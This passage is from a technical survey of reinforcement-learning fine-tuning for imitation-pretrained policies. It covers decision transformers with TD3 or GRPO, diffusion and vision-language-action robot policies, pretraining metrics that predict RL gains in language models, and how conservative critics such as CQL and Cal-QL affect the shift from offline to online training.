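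Stopping too early also has a drawback. A much earlier checkpoint starts with a lower success rate, and whether it overtakes the others depends on the task and the amount of online practice. Sun and colleagues look for a checkpoint that balances these concerns without running the robot. They sample many actions for each held-out state and compare them with the demonstrator's action. The errors of the closest samples show whether good actions are still available, and the errors of the worst samples show how unreliable the policy is. For a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, they used this method to select epoch 46 out of 200. Over 20 starting positions, that policy beat the final one by 10 percentage points on single attempts and by 20 on the best of five.

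The same study independently tested posterior cloning. It preserved pass@10 better than ordinary cloning did, but its extra variation lowered pass@1 on some tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that a noisy action may no longer fit the unaltered camera image. When they instead trained on a mixture of real data and generated pairs of observations and actions, pass@10 stayed high and pass@1 matched or exceeded that of ordinary cloning.

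### Pretraining scores and later gains in language models

Language models often go through the same two stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches them to predict the words of recorded solutions, and reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested which measurements after the first stage predict performance after the second. They trained models with 8 and 12 billion parameters on mathematical solutions, varying how many examples they used and how many times they repeated them. They then ran reinforcement learning and averaged the models' accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

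A rank correlation of 1 means that a measurement put the models in exactly the order in which they finished:

| Measured before reinforcement learning | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Loss on held-out solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

In a linear fit to the Llama results, single-attempt accuracy explained only 43% of the variation in final scores. Training on the same examples for eight epochs instead of two raised accuracy after the first stage but lowered it after the second.

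The held-out loss is a good predictor here because it rises when a model overfits repeated examples, even if accuracy is still improving. Kang and colleagues could not use it to compare models trained on different datasets, because the loss also depends on how closely each dataset resembles the held-out examples. Pass@64 was still a good predictor in that comparison, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98.

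In other cases, a lower loss goes with worse coverage even without overfitting. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure coverage over whole responses. For responses y drawn from the data distribution β, they calculate

Cov_N = the probability that β(y | x) / π(y | x) is at least N

where x is the prompt. A *low* value is good, because it means that the model has made few responses N times rarer than they are in the data. The cross-entropy depends on the average logarithm of this ratio, so a large improvement on common responses can hide a loss on rare ones.

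In the experiment, a small transformer had to find a path through a graph with eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data showed one of them. A parity rule determined which path was shown in 90% of the graphs, and the opposite rule did in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but doing so was too hard for the model. Every training batch contained new examples, so the model could not memorise them.

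Over 50,000 training steps, the KL divergence from the data kept falling. Coverage improved until about the middle of training and then got worse, because fitting the common rule better made the model lose the less common one.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can't tell the two kinds of graph apart and follows each rule half the time. Its cross-entropy is 0.69, and it finds the right path within eight attempts on 99.6% of the graphs. If it follows the common rule 90% of the time, its cross-entropy falls to 0.33, but it finds the right path within eight attempts on only 95.7%. Almost all the failures are on graphs with the rarer rule, where the model had the most left to learn.

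Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, also found that longer training with cross-entropy can lower accuracy over several attempts. They trace the decline to overconfidence and reverse it with a loss that limits the model's confidence.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on logic puzzles before and after identical reinforcement learning. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, the supervised loss that gave the best results before reinforcement learning gave the worst results afterwards. This loss trained the model only on tokens to which it already assigned high probability, which probably made it more confident without teaching it much that was new.

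In this comparison, accuracy over many attempts did not always rank the methods correctly either. It measures whether a model can produce a correct answer, but other factors also affect how well reinforcement learning works. Zhang and colleagues gave recorded tokens less weight when the model was unlikely to continue as the recording did. This raised the same 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%. Some recorded behaviour is therefore of little use for fine-tuning, because the model will almost never reach the situations where that behaviour helps.

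### When ordinary cloning is enough

The case for changing the imitation stage weakens with more demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues used few demonstrations so that fine-tuning had room to improve the policy. In their tests on the square-nut task, posterior cloning led to better fine-tuning than ordinary cloning with 30 demonstrations, but ordinary cloning did just as well with 50.

The main theoretical result in *The Coverage Principle* also favours ordinary training, showing that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as data increases. In a second graph experiment, the KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same. A model can therefore have a high loss over long sequences and still be a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

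In the simplified mathematical setting of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a longer supervised stage lowers the error that reinforcement learning eventually reaches. Reinforcement learning alone starts with a plateau, because a model with low accuracy rarely earns a reward. Stopping imitation early to preserve variety is therefore worthwhile only once the model succeeds often enough to learn from its rewards.

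A large dataset can still cover some states poorly, because the posterior formula depends on the number of examples in each state. Thousands of hours of robot data may include many cups but only a few charger plugs caught on the rim of a socket. Skilled demonstrators may rarely have needed to recover from that mistake. If they never backed the plug off to realign it, even perfect coverage of their behaviour would leave that action out, and the robot would have to discover it during fine-tuning.

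## How can reward gradients be added to a sequence policy?

Even if a robot discovers that backing off frees a caught plug, the imitation loss gives that action no more weight than any other in the buffer. Two main kinds of method add a reward gradient. An actor-critic method shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. A policy-gradient method makes the better actions in the policy's own rollouts more likely. Both can fine-tune decision transformers, but they need very different amounts of interaction with the environment.

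### Moving actions up the critic's slope

*Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, by Yan, Schwing and Wang, keeps the decision transformer's imitation loss and adds a critic to it. For a recorded action a in state s, the loss is

(μ − a)² − α Q(s, μ)

where μ is the action that the transformer outputs and α is 0.1 during fine-tuning. The first term pulls μ towards the recorded action, and the second pulls it towards actions with a higher estimated return. The program computes the slope of Q with respect to the action and passes it back through μ to the transformer's weights. This is the slope ∂g/∂a that return conditioning lacks.

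Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows how the two terms balance:

μ = a + (α/2) × ∂Q/∂a

With α = 0.1, a slope of 2 in Q moves the action by 0.1. The loss doesn't rescale Q, so the same α has more influence in tasks with larger returns.

Small shifts can add up because each new action enters the buffer as a recorded action. In the one-state task with the hidden peak at 0, the reward below the peak is (a + 1)², with slope 2(a + 1). Suppose the critic is exact and each round refits the policy fully to its latest action, ignoring the return labels. The distance from −1 then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per round, so a policy that starts at −0.99 reaches the peak after about 44 rounds. With the imitation term alone, it would stay at −0.99.

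This only works if the slope is roughly right. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the critic overrates, so errors in the critic become errors in behaviour. Yan and colleagues therefore use TD3, a version of DDPG with three safeguards:

- Twin critics: two networks estimate Q, and the training target uses the smaller estimate.
- Smoothed targets: the program adds a little random noise to the next action before evaluating it, so a narrow spike in Q has less effect.
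- Delayed policy updates: the critics get 600 updates per round and the policy gets 300.

The target for both critics is

r + γ × min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there plus the noise. Slowly changing copies of the networks compute it, which keeps the target from shifting with every update. In the earlier charger example, a single critic's estimate of 0.8 for the next action gave a target of 0.72. If a second critic estimated 0.7, the target would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

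The critics take only the current state and action as input, while the policy also receives a history. Their estimates therefore average over the history lengths that the policy receives in training. Yan and colleagues also tried a critic with memory on Hopper, but it was much less stable. The critics without memory add about 20% to the training time.

### Locomotion results

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned on 12 locomotion datasets for up to 500,000 steps, with five seeds each. These are the average final scores, by type of offline data:

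| Offline data | Imitation alone | TD3 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| Medium | 75.9 | 94.0 | 99.0 |
| Medium-replay | 71.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| All | 55.1 | 87.6 | 88.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the TD3 gradient. Adding the imitation loss raises the overall average by less than a point, but the paper's text gives a lower average of 84.2 for TD3 alone, which would make the difference about four points.

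Adding reward gradients to imitation helps most when the data contains little good behaviour to imitate. On HalfCheetah with random data, imitation alone ended at 2.2, TD3 alone at 68.6 and the combination at 59.4. The combination scored lower than TD3 alone because the imitation loss kept pulling the policy towards random actions. On HalfCheetah-medium, where the online decision transformer had stalled at about 42, the combination reached 76.9. On Hopper-medium, imitation alone did best, scoring 97.8 compared with 89.1 for the combination.

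The combination needed TD3's safeguards. When plain DDPG replaced TD3, the average score fell 19.2 points during fine-tuning, to 22.9. The advantage over imitation also held when the environment gave rewards only every five steps, which makes it harder to tell which action earned them. In that setting, the averages were 53.4 for imitation, 78.7 for TD3 and 76.3 for the two combined.

### Where TD3 needs the imitation loss

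The locomotion results alone would suggest dropping the imitation loss. Harder tasks give a different picture. In the Adroit tasks, a simulated hand turns a pen, hammers a nail, opens a door or moves a ball, with 24 to 30 numbers to set at every step. The table also includes implicit Q-learning (IQL), the critic-based method that served as a baseline for the online decision transformer:

| Tasks | Imitation alone | TD3 alone | Both | IQL |
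|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adroit | 38.7 | 31.9 | 87.8 | 61.1 |
| AntMaze, small and medium mazes | 4.0 | 29.1 | 93.2 | 80.3 |
| AntMaze, large mazes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.0 |

TD3 alone lost an average of 29.6 points on Adroit during fine-tuning. Yan and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, in which online exploration produces a poor policy and TD3 then struggles to recover. The loss was clearest on the ball-moving task with expert data, where TD3 alone fell from 107.1 to 0.4, while the combination fell from 107.6 to 91.4. Penalizing moves away from the pretrained policy's actions also prevented the losses on expert data, which supports this explanation.

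Forgetting can't explain every failure. With the hammer task's "cloned" data, which come partly from an imitation policy, the pretrained transformer scored about 1. It had almost no performance to lose, yet TD3 alone ended at 0.1, while TD3 with the imitation loss ended at 126.4. The dataset's average score is only 8.1, but the scores vary widely, so some episodes are much better. The combination likely did better because the imitation loss kept training the policy on these episodes until the critic could improve on them.

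A larger α sped up learning on one HalfCheetah dataset but made training unstable on one of the hammer datasets. The network also matters. On the Adroit tasks with cloned data, TD3 with an imitation loss failed when the policy was a simple network, even with a few more layers. It worked with a transformer, even without return labels, though not as well as the full method.

The transformer trained with the TD3 gradient never reached the goal in the large mazes. IQL on its own did, and the transformer also did fairly well there when Yan and colleagues replaced the TD3 gradient with one from IQL. But the IQL gradient failed to improve policies pretrained on random data. Yan and colleagues suggest that IQL's tendency to avoid unfamiliar actions helps it use offline data but hinders exploration.

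### Why relabelling breaks the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods can do without the imitation loss, and some do without a critic. The most common is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). For an action with advantage A, it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and *clip* limits this ratio to the given range. With ε = 0.2, a good action in a batch contributes no more gradient once its probability has risen by 20%.

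Yan and colleagues found that PPO did not work on decision transformers. Luo and Zhu traced the failure to hindsight return relabelling, which makes ρ unreliable because the policy was not conditioned on the new return when it chose its actions.

A one-dimensional Gaussian policy with σ = 0.1 shows why this makes training unstable. An action typically lies about 0.1 from the mean. If an update moves the mean 0.02 closer to it, the ratio is about 1.2. But under the relabelled return, the policy's mean may be 0.5 away from the action. The same move then gives a ratio of about 2.7, and the ratios multiply across action dimensions.

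The effect of clipping on these errors depends on the sign of the advantage. If ρ is 2.7 and the advantage is positive, the objective is capped at 1.2A, so the good action has no effect on the update. If the advantage is negative, the objective takes the smaller value, 2.7A, and the update pushes the bad action down 2.7 times as hard as it should.

Luo and Zhu solve this by training the policy with the same return-to-go inputs it received during the rollout. The reward now affects training through the advantage instead of the return-to-go label.

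### Comparing rollouts from the same state

Luo and Zhu's main method adapts *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), an algorithm from language model training. GRPO samples several answers to one question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no critic:

advantage = (return − group average) / group standard deviation

If four rollouts earn 40, 44, 46 and 50, their advantages are about −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39.

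A language model's answer gets a single reward, and every token in it shares the same advantage. This works badly for a robot that takes a thousand actions, because good and bad steps in the same episode all get the same credit. When Luo and Zhu used whole episodes on the four-legged Ant, the policy failed to learn. They therefore compare short rollouts that start from the same state. With their settings for Hopper, each iteration works as follows:

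1. Run a full episode with the current policy and add it to a buffer of up to 32 episodes.
2. Sample 16 episodes from the buffer and choose four states from each, favouring states where the policy's actions vary most.
3. Reset the simulator to each chosen state and run eight rollouts of 15 steps from there.
4. Continue each rollout for up to 400 steps, always taking the policy's average action, to see how well it turns out.
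5. Compute the advantages within each group of eight, leaving out rollouts whose return is within 2 points of the group's average.
6. Update the policy on the 15-step rollouts with the clipped objective. The extra steps from step 4 count only towards the return.

All eight rollouts begin in the same state, so differences in return reflect the policy's actions rather than its starting point. Training was much less stable when groups mixed starting states.

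The method uses a single ratio for each short rollout, the product of the ratios at its steps. This matches the advantage, which also applies to the whole rollout, and it worked better than separate ratios. Multiplying the ratios is also a reason to keep rollouts short, because small changes compound. If every action becomes 1% more likely, the ratio is 1.16 after 15 steps but 2.7 after 100. In the experiments, longer rollouts destabilised training, while very short ones varied too little to compare.

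A real robot can't return to the moment when a plug slipped. For such cases, Luo and Zhu give a version that samples a group of actions in one state and scores them with a TD3 critic instead of running them. It performed well on the one Ant dataset where they tested it, but it needs a critic, which GRPO was meant to avoid.

### PPO with a value network

Luo and Zhu's version of PPO needs no resets. It collects 8 or 16 full episodes per iteration and trains a value network V(s), which estimates the return from a state without considering a particular action. The advantage comes from the network's surprises, the temporal-difference errors

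δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is the error at its own step, plus γλ times the next error, plus (γλ)² times the error after that, and so on. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, an error of 0.1 now and 0.2 at the next step gives an advantage of about 0.29. Lowering λ makes the advantage depend more on the value network and less on the rewards that followed.

Removing the relabelling may not be the only reason this version works. Yan and colleagues had attributed PPO's failure to differences between rollouts and training in both the requested return and the history length. Luo and Zhu pretrained the locomotion policies on 20-step histories but mostly cut the history to a single step during fine-tuning, which also removes the mismatch in history length. Most of their results therefore come from policies that no longer use earlier steps, and provide little evidence about tasks that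 require memory.

### Results without the imitation loss

These are the average final scores in Luo and Zhu's comparison, where "TD3 mix" is the combination of TD3 and imitation:

| Tasks and data | Imitation | TD3 mix | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, random | 20.1 | 82.3 | 107.7 | 106.7 |
| Locomotion, medium and medium-replay | 85.1 | 111.2 | 116.7 | 129.6 |
| Adroit | 8.1 | 97.9 | 65.2 | 109.2 |
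| AntMaze, smallest maze | 76.5 | 99.5 | 23.5 | 96.9 |

The results on random data are the clearest evidence that the objective was limiting these policies. The policies had almost nothing useful to imitate and started with an average score of 12.7, yet both policy-gradient methods raised them above the reference expert. But since pretraining contributed so little, this is closer to learning from scratch than to improving a good imitation policy. The medium data provide a better test of that improvement, and GRPO also has the highest average there.

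PPO was much less reliable. It ended at 0.2 on the door task with cloned data, fell from 33.1 to 9.9 on the pen task with human data, and fell from 50 to 0 on the simplest AntMaze task. GRPO did not collapse like this, but it scored only 83.6 on Hopper-medium-replay, where the TD3 mix reached 107.9.

All of these averages rest on three seeds, and some results vary widely between them. GRPO's score on Walker with random data has a standard deviation of 33. The baselines also differ between papers. Imitation scored 89.3 in the simplest maze in Luo and Zhu's experiments, but only 15.9 in Yan and colleagues'. Luo and Zhu also left out the medium and large mazes and HalfCheetah, where the online decision transformer stalled most clearly.

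The biggest drawback is the amount of interaction these methods need. Luo and Zhu estimate that their methods use several to tens of times more than the TD3 mix. Their settings imply an even larger gap for GRPO on Hopper, where each iteration runs 512 rollouts of up to 415 steps, or about 212,000 steps if the robot never falls. The original online decision transformer had 200,000 steps for a whole run. The learning curves are plotted by iteration, so they don't show which method learns most per step.

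In return, the policy-gradient methods do about 37 times less gradient computation per iteration. They can also start from any pretrained decision transformer, whereas the TD3 mix trains its critics during pretraining. They are therefore a good choice when simulated experience is easy to generate, but less so on a real robot.

### Policy gradients for diffusion policies

The ratio ρ requires the probability of an action, which a Gaussian policy provides directly. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over many steps. Countless noise paths can lead to the same action, and adding up their probabilities is impractical. *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) explains that this is why PPO can't be applied directly.

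Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, solve this by treating every refinement step as an action of its own. Each step draws from a Gaussian whose mean the network predicts, so its probability is easy to calculate. If a⁰ is the finished action and aᴷ is the initial noise, the log-probability of a path is

Σ log π(aᵏ⁻¹ | aᵏ, s)

summed over the refinement steps. The robot earns a reward only after it carries out a⁰, and PPO passes the credit back through the steps that produced it. The method, called DPPO, often trains only the last few steps and leaves the earlier ones frozen. In the Robomimic tests where the policy saw exact object positions, for example, it trained the last 10 of 20 steps.

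DPPO reached over 90% success on a difficult two-armed transport task in these tests. It also improved the pretrained policy in all six furniture-assembly settings, while the success rate of a Gaussian policy trained with PPO fell to zero in four of them, apart from one seed. One likely reason is that DPPO explores more usefully. A Gaussian policy adds noise to the finished action, but a diffusion policy adds it while generating the action, and each later step pulls the action back towards those in the demonstrations.

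The difference was largest on a real robot. After training in simulation, DPPO attached a table leg in 16 of 20 attempts. The Gaussian policy succeeded 88% of the time in simulation but failed every real attempt, apparently because its movements were jittery. Adding an imitation loss raised the Gaussian policy's real success rate to 50% but cut its simulated success rate to 53%, so imitation made the behaviour more realistic but limited how much it could improve.

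DPPO still depends on what the demonstrations cover. On a simulated kitchen task with incomplete demonstrations, it did not reach near-perfect performance. It also needed far more interaction on HalfCheetah than off-policy methods that kept expert data in the replay buffer.

### Policy gradients for robot action models

A VLA that outputs discrete tokens gives each one a probability, so PPO and GRPO apply directly. Flow-matching models have a problem similar to that of diffusion policies. Once the initial noise is fixed, every later step is deterministic, so there are no step probabilities to compare and the steps add no exploration. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers two ways to add randomness. One trains a small network to choose how much Gaussian noise to add at each step, and discards the network after fine-tuning. The other turns the deterministic flow into a random process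 that, in theory, produces the same distribution of actions. To save computation, this second method adds noise at only one randomly chosen step per action chunk.

Large imitation policies can improve under online reinforcement learning, and the gains in simulation can be very large. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) reports that GRPO raised the average success rate of one VLA from 42.1% to 98.1% on the Libero benchmark. On the long tasks, the success rate rose from 11.9% to 93.6%.

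The gains are smaller in other recent work. In *Z-1* (Zioneer Robot Team, 2026), GRPO raised a flow-matching model's average success on 24 simulated household tasks from 67.4% to 80.6%. As in Luo and Zhu's method, the rollouts in a group can share a starting point. One rollout moves the arm close to the object, and the program copies the simulator's state so the others continue from there. The comparison then focuses on the grasp instead of the approach. The team trained each task separately and chose which parts of the method to use based on problems seen during training, so the result reflects careful tuning and doesn't show how well one fixed recipe would work across tasks.

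More training doesn't always help. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) tested PPO on ten long Libero tasks, and the average success rate rose from 66.2% to 76.2% after 40 steps, then fell to 74.2% after 60. In another test with ten tasks, the average rose from 45.9% to 61.3%. Over the same 1,000 episodes in that test, the fine-tuned policies succeeded in 231 where the original policies had failed, and failed in 77 where the originals had succeeded.

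GRPO also works poorly when the starting policy rarely succeeds. If all the rollouts in a group fail, their rewards equal the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. With groups of eight, this happens 66% of the time at a success rate of 5%, and 92% of the time at 1%.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, relabel these failures with instructions instead of returns. Suppose a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape there instead. A vision-language model watches the video and writes an instruction that matches what the robot did. It then scores every rollout in the group on that instruction, so some now count as successes.

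The relabelling works here because the method corrects the ratio. The numerator uses the new instruction, while the denominator keeps the instruction the robot was following when it acted. An exact correction would also multiply in the ratios from all earlier steps, but that product has a median of only about two trillionths. Xu, Jiang and colleagues therefore use only the current step's ratio, which has a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias but keeps training stable. A decision transformer could in principle relabel returns in the same way, with the achieved return in the numerator and the requested return in the denominator.

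On a simulated task of closing a microwave, the success rate of ordinary GRPO stayed at zero, while GRPO with relabelling reached 60% after 60 training steps. On a real robot arm that started with no successes, 160 rollouts raised the success rate to 56% with relabelling and 22% without it.

Another way to reduce interaction is to train partly on rollouts from a *world model*, a network that predicts what the robot's camera would see next. *ReCal-VLA* (2026) mixes these with simulator rollouts and regularly checks the predictions against the simulator. Starting from a Libero model trained with one demonstration, it reached an average success rate of 68.8%, compared with 44.6% for GRPO in the simulator alone. On the long tasks, the rates were 28.2% and 14.6%, so a weak starting policy remains a serious obstacle even with the right objective.

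## Why can a critic damage the policy at first, and do conservative objectives prevent it?

A critic's slope is useful only if it is roughly right, and critics are least reliable on actions that are rare in the data. A policy has to try some of those actions to improve.

### How one bad estimate spreads

A critic network outputs a value for every action, including actions it has no data on. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the term *extrapolation error* for the mistakes that result. Suppose a robot's data on a stuck plug contain only straight pushes, worth 0.6, and never a sideways twist, which would bend the pins and earn nothing. The damage can then happen in four steps:

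1. The critic happens to output 0.8 for twisting.
2. Policy training raises the critic's estimate, so the policy changes from pushing to twisting.
3. The critic computes its next targets from the policy's new action. With γ = 0.9, the target for the previous step rises from 0.54 to 0.72, and the target for the step before that rises from about 0.49 to 0.65.
4. Every action that leads to the stuck plug now looks better than it is, which draws the policy towards that state.

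*SMAC* (2026) describes the same loop. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out, because the policy is trained to favor the actions with the highest estimates. If ten untried actions are all worth 0.5 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 0.65. TD3's twin critics reduce this bias but can't remove it when both overestimate the same action.

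In online training, the robot would eventually twist the plug and earn nothing, which would correct the critic. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that offline training has no such correction. When a pretrained policy goes online, the critic gets these corrections only after the policy has acted on its errors.

### A good policy with a new critic

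*Analyzing and Overcoming Degradation in Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning*, by Wexler, Sarafian and Kraus (2022), is an early study of this problem. They trained TD3 on four simulated robots until the policy was fairly good, then copied the policy, but not its critic, into a new agent. The new agent's policy stayed fixed for the first 50,000 steps while a new critic learned from the results. In most runs, the return fell sharply as soon as the policy started to change. Recovery took about 500,000 iterations, while learning from scratch took about a million. The fall was smaller when they also copied the old critic or the old replay buffer.

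To find the cause, Wexler and colleagues compared the new critic's value for the policy's own action with its values for randomly altered versions of that action. For a HalfCheetah policy with a return of about 10,000, the policy's own action ranked at the 52nd percentile on average, so the new critic gave higher values to almost half of the altered actions. The original critic put the same policy's actions at the 95th percentile. Its training data included many worse actions, while the new critic's contained only 50,000 steps of competent behaviour.

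Recovery is slow for a related reason. After a short period of updates, the robot reached states that were missing from the critic's data. The critic's outputs there were close to those of an untrained network, so its gradients did not reliably lead the policy back to its old behaviour. Wexler and colleagues did not see the same drop in performance with on-policy methods such as PPO, which reinforce only actions the policy has taken.

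Better policies also lost more performance. Wexler and colleagues attribute this to their larger returns, which produce larger gradients and so larger policy updates. This explanation is less certain because TD3 normally uses the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels out differences in gradient size.

Their remedy mixes the critic's gradient with imitation. The critic gets more weight as the policy's own actions rise in its ranking, so the imitation constraint fades once the critic can tell good actions from bad ones. These are the returns on HalfCheetah over a million steps:

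| Initial return | Method | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | TD3 | −589 | 9,626 | 7,180 |
| About 4,000 | TD3 with fading imitation | 2,690 | 8,520 | 6,194 |
| About 10,000 | TD3 | −1,084 | 11,381 | 8,865 |
| About 10,000 | TD3 with fading imitation | 7,393 | 10,875 | 10,169 |

The constraint prevented most of the fall in both cases. It raised the average return when the starting policy was good, but lowered it when the starting policy was mediocre and could gain more by changing. Smaller gradients, a lower learning rate and fixed imitation penalties involved the same compromise between a safe start and fast learning.

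### Keeping the policy near the data

Offline reinforcement learning has had to deal with extrapolation error from the beginning, so its methods are the natural place to look for a cure. The simplest is Fujimoto and Gu's TD3+BC, which trains the policy to maximise the average over the data of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. These are the same two terms that Yan and colleagues later used for decision transformers. The squared distance limits how far an error in Q can pull the policy. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes how TD3+BC also divides Q by its average absolute value in each batch, so the balance between the two terms does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

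TD3+BC matched the best offline methods of its time in less than half their running time. But Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies from every offline method they tested, including their own TD3+BC, varied a great deal between episodes and between evaluations late in training. Policies that TD3 trained online were much steadier. A single evaluation before fine-tuning can therefore be an unreliable baseline, and part of an apparent collapse may be instability that was already there.

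The same penalty can limit how much the policy improves online. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only*, added an imitation term to soft actor-critic (SAC), which is similar to TD3 but has a stochastic policy. The term eliminated the initial drop in performance but could lower final performance. When they cloned only the latest 20,000 steps, the policy improved faster at first, but its performance later collapsed. This resembles the collapses that Islam and colleagues saw when cloning continued on online data alone.

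### Lowering the values of unseen actions

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) changes the critic instead. Its loss is

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average squared temporal-difference error

The first part of the conservative objective is a penalty that lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to choose and raises the values of actions in the data. The two effects cancel out when these are the same actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the temporal-difference error keeps the values of recorded actions close to their targets, so the penalty mostly lowers the values of actions outside the data.

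For a one-step task with a separate value for each action, setting the derivative of this loss to zero gives

Q(a) = r(a) − α × (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

where β is the distribution of the data. In the three-action task with fixed rewards, suppose that α is 0.1 and that the policy has begun to try C more often than the demonstrators did:

| Action | Share of data | Policy's probability | True value | CQL's value |
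|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.229 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.462 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.100 |

The best action, C, now has the lowest value because the policy chooses it ten times as often as the data do. If the policy then chooses C less often, the penalty on C shrinks, so the policy and the penalty reach a balance that keeps the policy close to the data. If an action never appears in the data, no term in the loss raises its value, and only the network's tendency to give similar actions similar values keeps it from falling.

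Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL underestimates the policy's average value if α is large enough. In the table, the estimated average is 0.309 and the true average is 0.400. CQL can still overestimate single actions, as it does for A. Dropping the term for recorded actions would give a lower bound for every action, but a much looser one for the policy as a whole. This caution helps offline, where CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, particularly on datasets that mixed several kinds of behaviour.

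### What pessimism costs online

Fine-tuning needs to discover undervalued actions such as C. The robot can correct C's value by trying it, but *RankQ* (2026) notes that unlearning the pessimism usually takes many updates, even after exploration has covered the action. In *ANCHOR*'s (2026) experiments, keeping the CQL penalty during fine-tuning could limit final performance.

Pessimism can also make performance drop immediately. Suppose the pretrained policy's actions are worth 0.6, but CQL estimates their value at only 0.1. While exploring, the robot tries an action worth 0.3, and the critic learns this value before it has corrected its estimates for the old actions. The new action now seems three times as good as the old ones, and a policy that switches to it loses half its return. The ranking can change in this way because new data correct the estimates only for actions the robot tries,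 so the estimates don't all rise together.

*Cal-QL* found signs of this process in a simulated pick-and-place task. CQL's average Q-value was far too low after pretraining and jumped when fine-tuning began. The success rate dropped, then recovered as the Q-values reached a realistic scale. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that the drop after switching from CQL to SAC was worse when α had been larger.

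### A floor under the critic's values

The method that *Cal-QL* proposes keeps CQL's penalty but stops it from pushing values too low. In the first average of the CQL penalty, it replaces Q(s, a) with

max(Q(s, a), V_ref(s))

where V_ref(s) is the value of a reference policy, normally the one that collected the data. When Q falls below V_ref, the maximum equals V_ref, which doesn't depend on the critic's weights. The gradient of this term is then zero, and the downward push stops. The return-to-go of the recorded episode can serve as V_ref, so the change takes about one line of code.

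If the reference policy in the example is worth 0.4, the pretrained policy's estimated value should stay at about 0.4 or higher, so the action worth 0.3 no longer looks attractive. An action worth more than the reference, such as 0.5, might still displace the better old actions.

The theory behind the method divides the policy's shortfall from the best possible return into two parts:

(best return − critic's highest estimate) + (critic's highest estimate − policy's return)

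Pessimism keeps the second part small but makes the first large. Keeping the critic's value estimates at or above V_ref limits the first part to the difference in value between the best policy and the reference policy.

The main experiment covers 11 tasks with mazes, a simulated kitchen, a robot hand and a pick-and-place arm. Regret is the average shortfall during fine-tuning, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst):

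| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC without the penalty | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC with offline data, no pretraining | – | 23 | 0.86 |

Cal-QL had the best final score on 9 of the 11 tasks. The online decision transformer, which ran only on the four maze tasks, improved from 0 to an average of 2.

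Removing CQL's penalty at the start of fine-tuning made no difference on the two medium mazes, where both versions reached 98. On the two large mazes, CQL rose to 87 and 76 with the penalty and fell to 0 without it. This limits how far the result in *ANCHOR* generalises, because a critic without any pessimism can go back to overrating untried actions.

The floor matters most when the data are narrow. On a maze dataset from a scripted controller that always used the same start and goal, CQL's performance fell when fine-tuning began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not fall. On a varied dataset from a maze of the same size, the two methods performed about equally well because CQL's values were rarely below the reference. Imitation data are usually narrow, so policies pretrained on them are likely to need the floor.

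Cal-QL did less well in later comparisons. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* confirms that Cal-QL avoids the initial drop, but finds that it then improves much more slowly than the paper's own method. In *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran Cal-QL on four robot-hand datasets that came partly from cloned policies, and it scored about 0 on all of them. A method that constrains the policy instead of the critic scored 115 on the pen task and 84 on the hammer task. Cal-QL had scored above 90 on three hand tasks in its original tests, but with different datasets.

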